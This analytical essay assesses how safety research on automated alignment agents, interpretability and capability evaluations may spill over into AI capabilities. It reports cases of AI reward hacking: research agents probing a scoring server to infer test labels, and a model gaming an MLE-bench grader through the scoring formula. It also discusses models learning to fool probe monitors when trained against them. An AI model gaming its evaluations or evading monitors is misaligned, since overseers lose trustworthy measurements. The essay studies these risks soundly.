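In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and had reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a "97% performance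 improvement vs. 23%". Both figures are shares of a gap, so the improvement in accuracy could be much smaller.

The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test set. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but the methods' results on new data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse.

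The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The data compared the helpfulness of chat answers. Success would have given Anthropic a better judge of helpfulness for its main product, so this trial comes close to measuring spillover directly. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's own judgements too crudely, and they tried only one method, so a later attempt might do better.

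Other researchers at Anthropic used agents to correct particular faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. They trained small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

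Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the type of failure. For deception, its headline comparison is 85 percent for the agents against an average of 20 percent for the human researchers' proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20 percent. The humans also had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents' methods did keep working on safety tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

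The capability check is the most interesting detail for the question of spillovers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but not methods that made it better. That is sensible if the worry is an alignment tax, but a method that reduced a failure by making the model more capable overall would have passed. Reporting the gains as well as the losses would supply the capabilities measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for.

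The study also used a model grader for much more than *Constitutional AI* did. In one trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 by raising its score on Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because the agents were optimising for that same audit, some of the 65 percent may reflect what the audit happens to reward rather than better alignment. But the method needs only a grader and a score to raise, so product teams could use it to improve many other qualities.

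### What would serve capabilities research unchanged

Most of what Anthropic built for these two experiments is general equipment for machine-learning research.

| Part | What it did in the safety experiments | Changes needed for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Proposed ideas, wrote code, ran training | None |
| Forum, code store and leaderboard | Let agents build on one another's results | None |
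| Compute scheduling | Capped each run, stopped agents that had ceased to improve | None |
| Literature review | Surveyed methods for one failure | A new topic |
| Scoring server | Kept the answers away from the agents | New tests |
| Monitors | Looked for cheating in code and transcripts | Small changes to the rules |
| Safety tests and audits | Defined and measured the failures | Not much use |

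The general parts also seem to matter for the results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. In another comparison, removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Wen and colleagues also published advice that would help anyone managing research agents. Agents did better when each had a different starting direction, and worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

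The next tools on the list look just as general. Any lab would want the model Chen and colleagues propose, which would predict whether an experiment will succeed so that agents can skip poor ideas and stop bad runs early. The group also proposes work that is harder to repurpose, such as estimating how often a very rare failure will occur, or testing whether monitors can contain an AI system that is trying to cheat.

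General tools may even help capabilities research more than they help safety. Agents need a measurable score to work towards, and capabilities researchers have many. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a safety problem with one objective measure of success, and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on these fuzzier problems, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then speed up its capabilities research while placing false confidence in its safety research.

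Because of these features, oversight research plausibly has the highest spillover rate of any safety work. Suppose, in the running example, that a company uses one unit of its safety compute to build a tool that makes all research 10 percent more productive for a year. Capabilities research has 30 units, so it gains the equivalent of 3 more, and the spillover rate is 3.

### Would companies build the agents anyway?

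The obvious reply is that a safety team that builds a forum for its agents hardly gives AI companies a new idea, because they are already building research agents as fast as they can. Fist and colleagues collect statements from the heads of three of these companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated researcher". Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic might be one or two years from AI that builds its successor by itself, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that all the leading labs were focused on self-improving AI.

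In the example, if the capabilities team would have built the same tool two months later, the spillover lasts two months instead of a year, so it is worth half a unit and the rate falls from 3 to 0.5. If the capabilities team was only a week behind, the rate is about 0.06. For the leading companies, a short delay seems more likely than a long one. In Anthropic's experiments, capabilities work helped safety research more than the reverse. The safety researchers were using Claude models that the company had already developed, and they found that the agents worked best with little added structure.

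The reply is weaker outside those companies. Anthropic has published the code for both experiments, and a smaller developer with no research agents of its own might gain much more than a week from it. The reply is also weaker for oversight itself than for the tools. Fist and colleagues mention that AI progress could be limited if gains on problems with checkable answers don't carry over to messy tasks without them. A method that reliably rewarded good work on those messy tasks would solve a central problem in safety and remove that limit on capabilities. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents on its fuzzier research problems. These methods haven't yet been shown to do this on a production model, but success would probably bring a far larger spillover than any measured here.

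A floor that counted only work on how judges fail would still include research that helps products, because finding a judge's mistakes can also improve it. The theory behind such a floor is that a product needs a judge that is usually right, while safety needs one that a clever model can't fool. But in the OpenAI experiment, training small judges mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier judge had rated highly made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

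The reply also leaves little reason to count the cost of building general research agents towards a floor. If the company would have built the agents without a floor, reporting them as safety work is relabelling. If it wouldn't have, the agents are new, but the capabilities team will soon use them too.

Running the agents on safety problems should be treated differently, and it would probably use most of the compute. Wen and colleagues imagine thousands of agents working in parallel, which could meet a large floor without hiring anyone. An experiment on deception in a small model does little for capabilities, and an auditor can see from the scoring tests what the agents were asked to improve. But the agents also record every idea, failed run and correction, and Wen and colleagues recommend using these logs to train future automated researchers. If a company trained its general models on the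 logs, the safety compute would improve capabilities after all, so a floor that counts the running costs would also need a rule about who may use them.

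## Interpretability: from understanding models to improving them

Interpretability researchers study the computation that produces a model's writing, while the judges in oversight research work mostly from the writing itself. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and every layer of the model changes that list. Researchers call a pattern in the activations a feature if it matches something a person would recognise, such as whether a request is harmful. They often detect features with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. They also look for circuits, groups of parts that together carry out one step of the computation, and test a suspected circuit by switching it off and checking what the model can no longer do. To make models safer, researchers hope to detect deception or hidden faults that don't show in a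 model's answers.

Understanding how a model works could also help someone build a better one. It might suggest a new architecture, the structure whose parameters are learned in training, or reveal why training went wrong and how to fix it. A company could also sell interpretability tools or use them to improve its existing products. The effect on architectures is the easiest to trace because their designers often publish where their ideas came from.

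### From induction heads to Hyena

Most leading language models are Transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on any earlier token. Each layer contains many heads that do this in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head looks up the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction. The paper proposes that these heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt. Olsson's team presented the work as an early step towards reverse-engineering models to make them safer.

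The team had strong causal evidence only for small models, and correlations for larger ones. Later experiments added causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off the induction heads in models that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

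By the end of 2022, people looking for a cheaper replacement for attention had put the idea to use. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it at each token:

new state = A × old state + B × new token

output = C × new state + D × new token

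Training sets the matrices A to D. These models handled long inputs with little compute but were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tests to find out why. In the induction test, a special token appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The table gives their results for two earlier state space models, their own design (H3) and attention. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

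| Design | Induction test (chance: 5%) | Associative recall (chance: 25%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a sequence, so they built H3 to do both. One state space model holds the most recent tokens, and a second can hold a value for the rest of the text. To recall that "3" came after "a", the layer multiplies signals so that "3" enters the second model only if the token before it was "a". Another multiplication outputs the "3" only when "a" appears again.

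Interpretability clearly contributed to this design. Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's team with arguing that abilities of this kind account for most in-context learning. But they trace the associative recall test to a 2016 paper on neural network memory and describe the layer as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an older shortcut for computing attention. A researcher who had never heard of induction heads could have run the 2016 test and noticed the gap, though the induction test made it far more obvious.

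The last column of the table weakens the case further. Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on the induction test, yet with two attention layers added to each design, its perplexity was within 0.2 of H3's. The attention layers presumably handled the recall. These models were small, at about 125 million parameters, but the comparison is relevant to large models because those that later adopted layers needing less compute than attention also kept some attention layers.

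Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) credit interpretability most explicitly. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, which generalises H3, they describe their design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They used recall and induction tests to identify three properties of attention to preserve: its operation depends on the input, its number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can connect any two tokens. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times faster than optimised attention.

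According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), Hyena may fall short of attention when a task requires retrieving a specific token, the skill its designers had tested for, and this weakness motivated the next group of designs. The best known is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), which simplifies H3's layout and makes parts of the update rule depend on the current token, so that the model can store some information and ignore the rest. Gu and Dao report that Mamba with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size. They say they took their intuition from two toy tasks, one of them the induction test. Even Mamba draws only partly on interpretability, since the other task adapts an older copying test and earlier researchers had already tried special cases of the same mechanism.

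### What reached the frontier

By 2026, this family of more efficient layers was in large commercial models. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes frontier models that combine them with a smaller number of attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Nemotron-H uses Mamba-2, which descends directly from the work above. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention.

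The largest example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built on a relative of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts it as a frontier-level model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the new layers reduce the memory and computation needed for long inputs. It also reports Moonshot's claim that training became about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. That figure covers several changes, including better data, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the architecture.

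Both Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention rely on the delta rule, a way of correcting a memory before writing to it. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, write the matrix that updates the old state as:

A = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α)

Here *k* is the key under which the layer is about to store something. The number β sets how much of the old entry for that key to erase, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The values in α set how fast the memory fades. Siems and colleagues trace this use of the delta rule to work from 2021, the year before the induction-heads paper. The fading in Gated DeltaNet takes the same form as in Mamba-2, so the H3 line may have contributed something, but recurrent networks have had such gates since the 1990s.

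Recall tests have stayed in use longer than the designs they inspired. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026), for instance, proposes another layer of this type and tests it on recall with several keys at once, in sequences up to eight times longer than those used in training. Such tests let a designer reject a bad idea in an afternoon instead of after an expensive training run. This saves capabilities researchers time and money, though the 2016 test would have provided part of that saving.

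None of these accounts shows a frontier system that depends on the discovery of induction heads. Kimi K3 comes closest, but its central mechanism predates that discovery. The leading American companies don't publish the architectures of their best models, so those models could depend on it without anyone outside knowing.

The gain from a single success could still be large relative to the compute interpretability uses. Suppose, in the running example, that a finding lets capabilities researchers get the same results with 20 percent less compute, as Hyena did in small models. Their 30 units then do the work of 37.5. If someone would have found the same idea two months later anyway, the gain is two months' worth of 7.5 units a year, or 1.25 units. If the finding took one unit of safety compute, the spillover rate is 1.25, which more than cancels the slowdown from moving that unit to safety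 research. Hyena's saving didn't carry over to frontier models, so this example only illustrates how much one lucky discovery could yield.

### Attention sinks and a fault that designers fixed first

Attention sinks look at first like an example of the second route, finding a fault and repairing it. The weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to draw on still has to put the weight somewhere, often on the first token, whatever that token is. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that 46.7 percent of all attention in their standard model went to the first token.

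The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which lets a head contribute almost nothing when it isn't needed. The first token's share of attention dropped to 4.8 percent. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76 and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding twice as many parameters elsewhere in the model helped much less. Training also became more stable, and models did better on texts longer than those they had trained on.

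This improvement did reach the frontier. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists gated attention in about a quarter of Kimi K3's layers, and Siems and colleagues cite the Qwen paper for the gate in their own hybrid, which copies Kimi K3's proportions. But Qiu and colleagues found the gate by comparing more than 30 variants to learn how gates affect performance, not by starting from the attention sink. They then looked inside the best variant to explain why it worked. That analysis may help the next designer, since it suggested that a gate should often be close to zero and should differ between heads.

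Capabilities researchers also do this kind of interpretability work. Siems and colleagues counted how often each layer of a trained model used the extra freedom their design gave it, and they didn't need a safety team to do so. Interpretability that explains a performance gain is therefore likely to happen without a mandated floor, which reduces the spillover from safety researchers who do the same work.

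### Features as rewards

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has tried a more direct use. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims. The usual alternative, having a stronger model check every claim with a web search, is slow and expensive. The model's activations often contain some information about whether a claim is doubtful, and reading them takes very little compute.

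Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, and Goodfire trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawal or correction, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring the first 300 steps of training with probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The $3,818 covers only the scoring, and Goodfire also needed Gemini's labels to train the probes.

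Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer false claims, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model writing more accurately before any corrections. Fixing flagged claims accounted for 13 points. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in what it wrote next. This last effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. With the probes and corrections added, the original model made about 31 percent fewer false claims in total. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and kept the best.

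Goodfire's own staff made these measurements, using Gemini as the grader and a procedure much like the one that produced the training labels. They checked a sample by hand, but independent replication would be stronger evidence. The trained model did about as well as before on standard tests, with its MMLU score falling from 69.2 to 67.2 and its grade-school mathematics score rising from 72.3 to 73.0. By the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, this is a safety gain with hardly any spillover.

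That reading misses two things. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is easier to sell, so the method can still produce spillovers through the indirect channel. The method also applies beyond false claims. Prasad and colleagues present it as a reward that takes little compute and suits open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. They suggest using it next on sycophancy and on making code and reasoning shorter without loss of quality. Shorter reasoning would directly cut the cost of running a model. Capabilities researchers also badly need rewards for open-ended tasks, as the previous section explained.

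In one comparison, Goodfire used probes on Gemma's activations to choose among 256 proposed corrections. The choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than when Gemma rated the same corrections in words. This suggests that the activations contained a better ranking than Gemma could produce in writing. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so some of the advantage comes from that training.

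### Training against a monitor

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability probes as training rewards, even where this improves the model. A probe that detects false or deceptive statements is valuable because nobody has trained the model to satisfy it. Once the probe's reading becomes a reward, the model can raise its score by becoming more truthful or by producing something the probe misreads, and training reinforces either. A low reading could then mean either, so a company that improves its product this way can no longer rely on the probe to warn it of deception.

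Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and try to limit it. During training, they run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore influence the probes only through the words it writes, and separate checks penalise text that is unclear or off the point. In their experiment, the learned behaviour improved by Gemini's grading, and the probes chose corrections equally well from the trained model's own activations. They add that more intense training could change this.

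The frozen copy prevents one way of evading the probe, but a model can still learn to write text that fools it, much as RLHF models exploit a reward model. A web search can catch this when the text makes factual claims. No similar check exists for a probe for hidden intentions, which is wanted because the model's behaviour looks fine. Success with false claims is therefore weak evidence that the same method would be safe to use against deception.

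This kind of project can raise the spillover rate while reducing the safety value that justified counting it toward the floor. A company could reduce that loss by training a separate set of probes on different data and never using them to train the model. This protection is incomplete, because text that fools one probe may fool a similar one.

### Is the track record reassuring?

In an online discussion about safety research, one participant claimed that work on transparency had produced almost no capabilities spillover, and challenged others to name a single substantial advance that it had decisively influenced. Another offered Hyena as an example, provided that it delivered what its paper promised. Others argued that programmers in fields such as computer graphics rely on seeing what their systems are doing, and that people who train neural networks would surely work faster if they could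 do the same.

A separate essay on an effective altruism forum argued that interpretability can get more out of current models and guide the training of the next ones, even if a laboratory does nothing else. But its author conceded that developers mostly seemed to ignore the field, and knew of no case in which an interpretability finding had changed how a mainstream model was developed.

On the public evidence, nobody has met the challenge. Hyena drew substantially on interpretability research but did not become the design used in frontier models. Kimi K3 is a frontier model, but its delta rule is older than the induction-heads paper and its gated attention came from a search for better performance. Goodfire's method got more accurate answers from an existing model, which supports the essay's first claim, but that model had only 12 billion parameters and Goodfire measured the results itself.

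The challenge sets a high standard, however. The designer of a floor needs to know how much sooner advances arrive, so a test that saves a few months on a new layer counts even if it was not decisive. Public papers also record only part of the effect. If an engineer at a leading company finds the cause of a failed training run by examining activations, the company has good reason not to publish the finding.

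A less reassuring explanation for the good record is that interpretability may have had little practical effect so far on anything, including capabilities. A tool that could reliably find the cause of deceptive answers would probably also find the cause of wrong ones, and companies would use it for both. If so, the spillover rate will rise as the research succeeds, and the rate from the years when the tools were weak is a poor forecast for a field that a floor has suddenly made several times larger.

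## Evaluations: tests that become targets

Interpretability can't yet show what a model can do, so companies test the model to find out. Some safety evaluations test how a model behaves. One example is the automated audit of simulated conversations that Anthropic's agents tried to improve. Many others test whether a model has skills that could do serious harm, such as carrying out programming projects without supervision or speeding up AI research.

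Evaluation results can decide whether a company releases a model. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, OpenAI committed to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and to keep developing only those that scored "high" or lower. A later version bars OpenAI from deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. These rules depend on accurate tests, because if a test misses a dangerous skill, the company can release the model.

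### One task, two uses

Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, collected the views of 18 people who build or use training tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task has a prompt that states a problem, an environment where the model works on it, and a grader that scores the result. A safety test has the same three parts. An evaluator records the score, while a developer uses it as a reward in training. An employee of a company that builds these environments estimated that customers request them for training 10 to 20 times as often as for testing.

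A task is useful for training only if the model sometimes succeeds. When every attempt fails, the results don't show which approaches work better. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. A test of a dangerous skill is therefore poor training material while no model has that skill. It becomes good material when models begin to pass it, which is also when it matters most as a warning.

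The size of the spillover depends on whether anyone would pay for the skill. Few customers want a model that is good at planning a poisoning, so a developer gains little by training on a test of that skill. Developers gain more from training on tests of programming and AI research, which safety teams also track as dangers, because they can sell programming ability and use AI research ability to build better models.

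### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real fault report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to repair the code. Hidden unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour, then grade the repair. Some of these tests failed before the human programmer's repair and passed afterwards, and the rest passed both times. The model's repair must pass them all, so it has to fix the fault without breaking anything else they check.

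In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI explained that it used SWE-bench to track the Medium level of "model autonomy", one of the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. It was concerned that faulty problems made models look less capable than they were, so it had 93 programmers check 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one. They flagged 38.3 percent for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI dropped any problem to which at least one reviewer raised a serious objection, which removed 68.3 percent, and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the original.

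Within 18 months, SWE-bench Verified had become widely used. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

One reason was that many of the remaining problems were still faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84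 percent, so the leading models had almost no room left for real improvement.

The other reason was that models had already seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could recite the human-written fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. Training on the test may not have been deliberate, since the 12 projects are public and many developers train on public code. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

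### Did the test speed anything up?

Developers trained models to do well on SWE-bench. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes researchers training open models for software engineering to raise their scores on benchmarks like it. Developers also copied its format. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced what it calls the first training environment to combine real faults from the code-sharing site GitHub with tests a computer can run. Training on 491 recorded attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 13.6 points, to 20.6 percent.

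*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a broad move from benchmarks used only for evaluation towards training environments. It reports that SWE-Gym contained 2,438 tasks. By March 2026, *daVinci-Env* (2026) offered 45,320 environments, and a model trained on them scored 66.0 percent. *SWE-Universe* (2026) used the pass or fail result directly as a reward and reported a score of 75.3 percent. The daVinci-Env training also raised scores outside programming, by up to 12 points in mathematics and 5 in science.

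These projects show that a test used for safety became a target for developers, but they don't show that OpenAI's version caused the progress. The format they copied came from the original SWE-bench, which was already among the most popular tests of its kind when OpenAI adopted it. At the time, the best agents solved 20 percent of it and 43 percent of an easier subset. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to improve their models' programming. Without OpenAI's version, they would probably have kept aiming at the original.

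OpenAI added a cleaner measure. This may have helped developers, since a real improvement could easily go unnoticed on a test whose graders often rejected correct work. It's hard to say how many weeks this saved.

A test like this is now easy to replace as training material. Barber and Denain's sources put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, so 500 of them would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Even at $20,000 each, which the sources called rare, they would cost $10 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. A safety team that gave its test to the training team would therefore save the company very little today. It may have saved more in 2024, when developers had fewer places to buy such tasks.

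### Tests of AI research skill

OpenAI also built tests of whether AI agents can do AI research. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) created *MLE-bench* to understand the risk that automated engineers would accelerate the field. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent has 24 hours to train a model for each competition. The main score is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal on the human leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9 percent, or 34.1 percent with eight attempts at each competition.

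Chan and colleagues warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers, perhaps before anyone understood the effects. They still published the benchmark's code, to help research on agents and to make the risk of acceleration inside companies more visible.

Other researchers soon adapted MLE-bench for training. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) noted that MLE-bench lacked a training environment, and it supplied 150 training tasks. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used the benchmark's own grader as the reward. On 12 of its tasks, their 3-billion-parameter model beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22 percent. However, they trained the model separately on each task and then scored it on that same task, so the result is weak evidence of general skill.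 In an early version of the training, the model learned to do one task without machine learning, by writing out the scoring formula and searching the test text for a phrase that would score well.

The clearest case comes from Meta, where Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, had AI agents turn 60 MLE-bench tasks into 848 new training tasks. Each new task had 50 to 200 examples instead of an average of about 4 million, which cut the average time to run an agent's code from 196 seconds to 14. The researchers rewarded the model for each level it reached, from a valid entry up to a gold medal.

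They then tested the model on the 22 easiest MLE-bench tasks, which they had kept out of training. A 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family won medals on three of the tasks before training and on six afterwards. Claude 4.5 Sonnet won seven medals. The sample is small, and the gain depended on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. With one alternative scaffold, the Qwen model won three medals both before and after training. With another, it went from four to six.

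Meta used a test for a dangerous capability to train models in that same capability, although the models were well below the frontier. Meta could have started from Kaggle, which had thousands of completed competitions, but OpenAI's engineers had already selected suitable ones, rebuilt their graders and set the medal thresholds. That probably saved Meta weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's cleaned-up SWE-bench mainly improved a test that developers already had.

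Developers also use MLE-bench to advertise. *The FM Agent* (2025) presents an agent system, reports that it beat every earlier system on the benchmark, and suggests that it can outperform most human researchers on some tasks.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a later OpenAI test, would be harder to train on. It asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The researchers who wrote the papers helped break the work into 8,316 requirements, which a language model checks one by one. The best agent scored 21.0 percent in 2025. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training reached 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for o1.

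| Test | Problem | Grader | Cost of each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in a software project | Unit tests | Seconds |
| MLE-bench | Compete in a past Kaggle competition | Comparison with human entrants | About 200 seconds each time the agent runs its code |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a research paper | Language model with a list of requirements | About $66 per attempt |

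Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same problem. Grading 64 attempts at one PaperBench paper would cost more than $4,200, not counting the compute for the attempts. That expense gives some protection against models being trained on PaperBench, but it may not last. Meta's team made MLE-bench's tasks practical for training by shrinking the data, and language models that grade work could also become cheaper.

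### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the evaluator has used it badly. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test doesn't understate the risk. The choice of scaffold alone can make a large difference. GPT-4's score on the easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent, and GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench from 0.8 to 8.7 percent. Six attempts per competition raised GPT-4o's rate to 17.0 percent. Scaffolds still matter for newer models. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one Qwen model won two, four or six medals out of 22, depending on which of three scaffolds it used, before any extra training.

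In 2023, Tom Davidson and three colleagues expressed such gains in a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They defined the compute-equivalent gain as:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the technique / training compute actually used

A technique has a gain of 5 if it makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute. Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Adapting a model to use them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it, though some made the model far more expensive to run. Choosing the best of 100 solutions, for instance, had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test but cost about 200 times as much per answer.

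The gains came from other people's published experiments and mostly applied to particular tasks. Davidson's team estimated that InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but didn't help on many other language tests. That fits earlier evidence that human feedback made existing abilities easier to use. Multipliers from 2023 don't measure what elicitation adds to a model in 2026, but they show why safety teams can't rely on a model's first score.

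Elicitation is awkward for a safety floor because success improves both safety testing and capabilities. A scaffold that reveals a dangerous programming skill also makes for a better programming product. The spillover is small when evaluators borrow an existing method, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4o with several open-source scaffolds. It becomes large when a safety team invents a better one, and a floor that funds thorough elicitation gives the team a reason to try.

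Davidson and his colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures apply at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous, to allow for later improvements. A buffer would also reduce the spillover, because a company with a wide margin has less need to search for the best possible scaffold. However, it would sometimes restrict harmless models.

### Keeping tests out of training

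After its audit, OpenAI recommended having experts write problems privately and protecting published ones with passwords. It also recommended canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find test material in their training data and remove it. Starace and colleagues kept some PaperBench material for internal use. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. According to Tessl, a software company, it has 1,865 tasks divided among public, held-out and commercial code. OpenAI has been reporting results from the public part, where it still found some signs that models had seen the problems, though these signs were rarer and milder.

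These measures protect a test's accuracy, but they do much less to prevent spillovers. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes 4,578 training environments from projects that don't appear in SWE-bench, but they train the same skill. Meta's team was just as careful with its 22 test tasks. An uncontaminated test even helps capabilities research, because it shows developers more reliably which training methods work.

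Outside evaluators could limit that signal by writing the test problems, keeping the graders private, and telling the company only whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company would then have nothing to train on and would learn little from the result. But its safety staff would also get little help in fixing any flaw the test revealed, and outside evaluators may lack the access they need to draw out the model's best performance.

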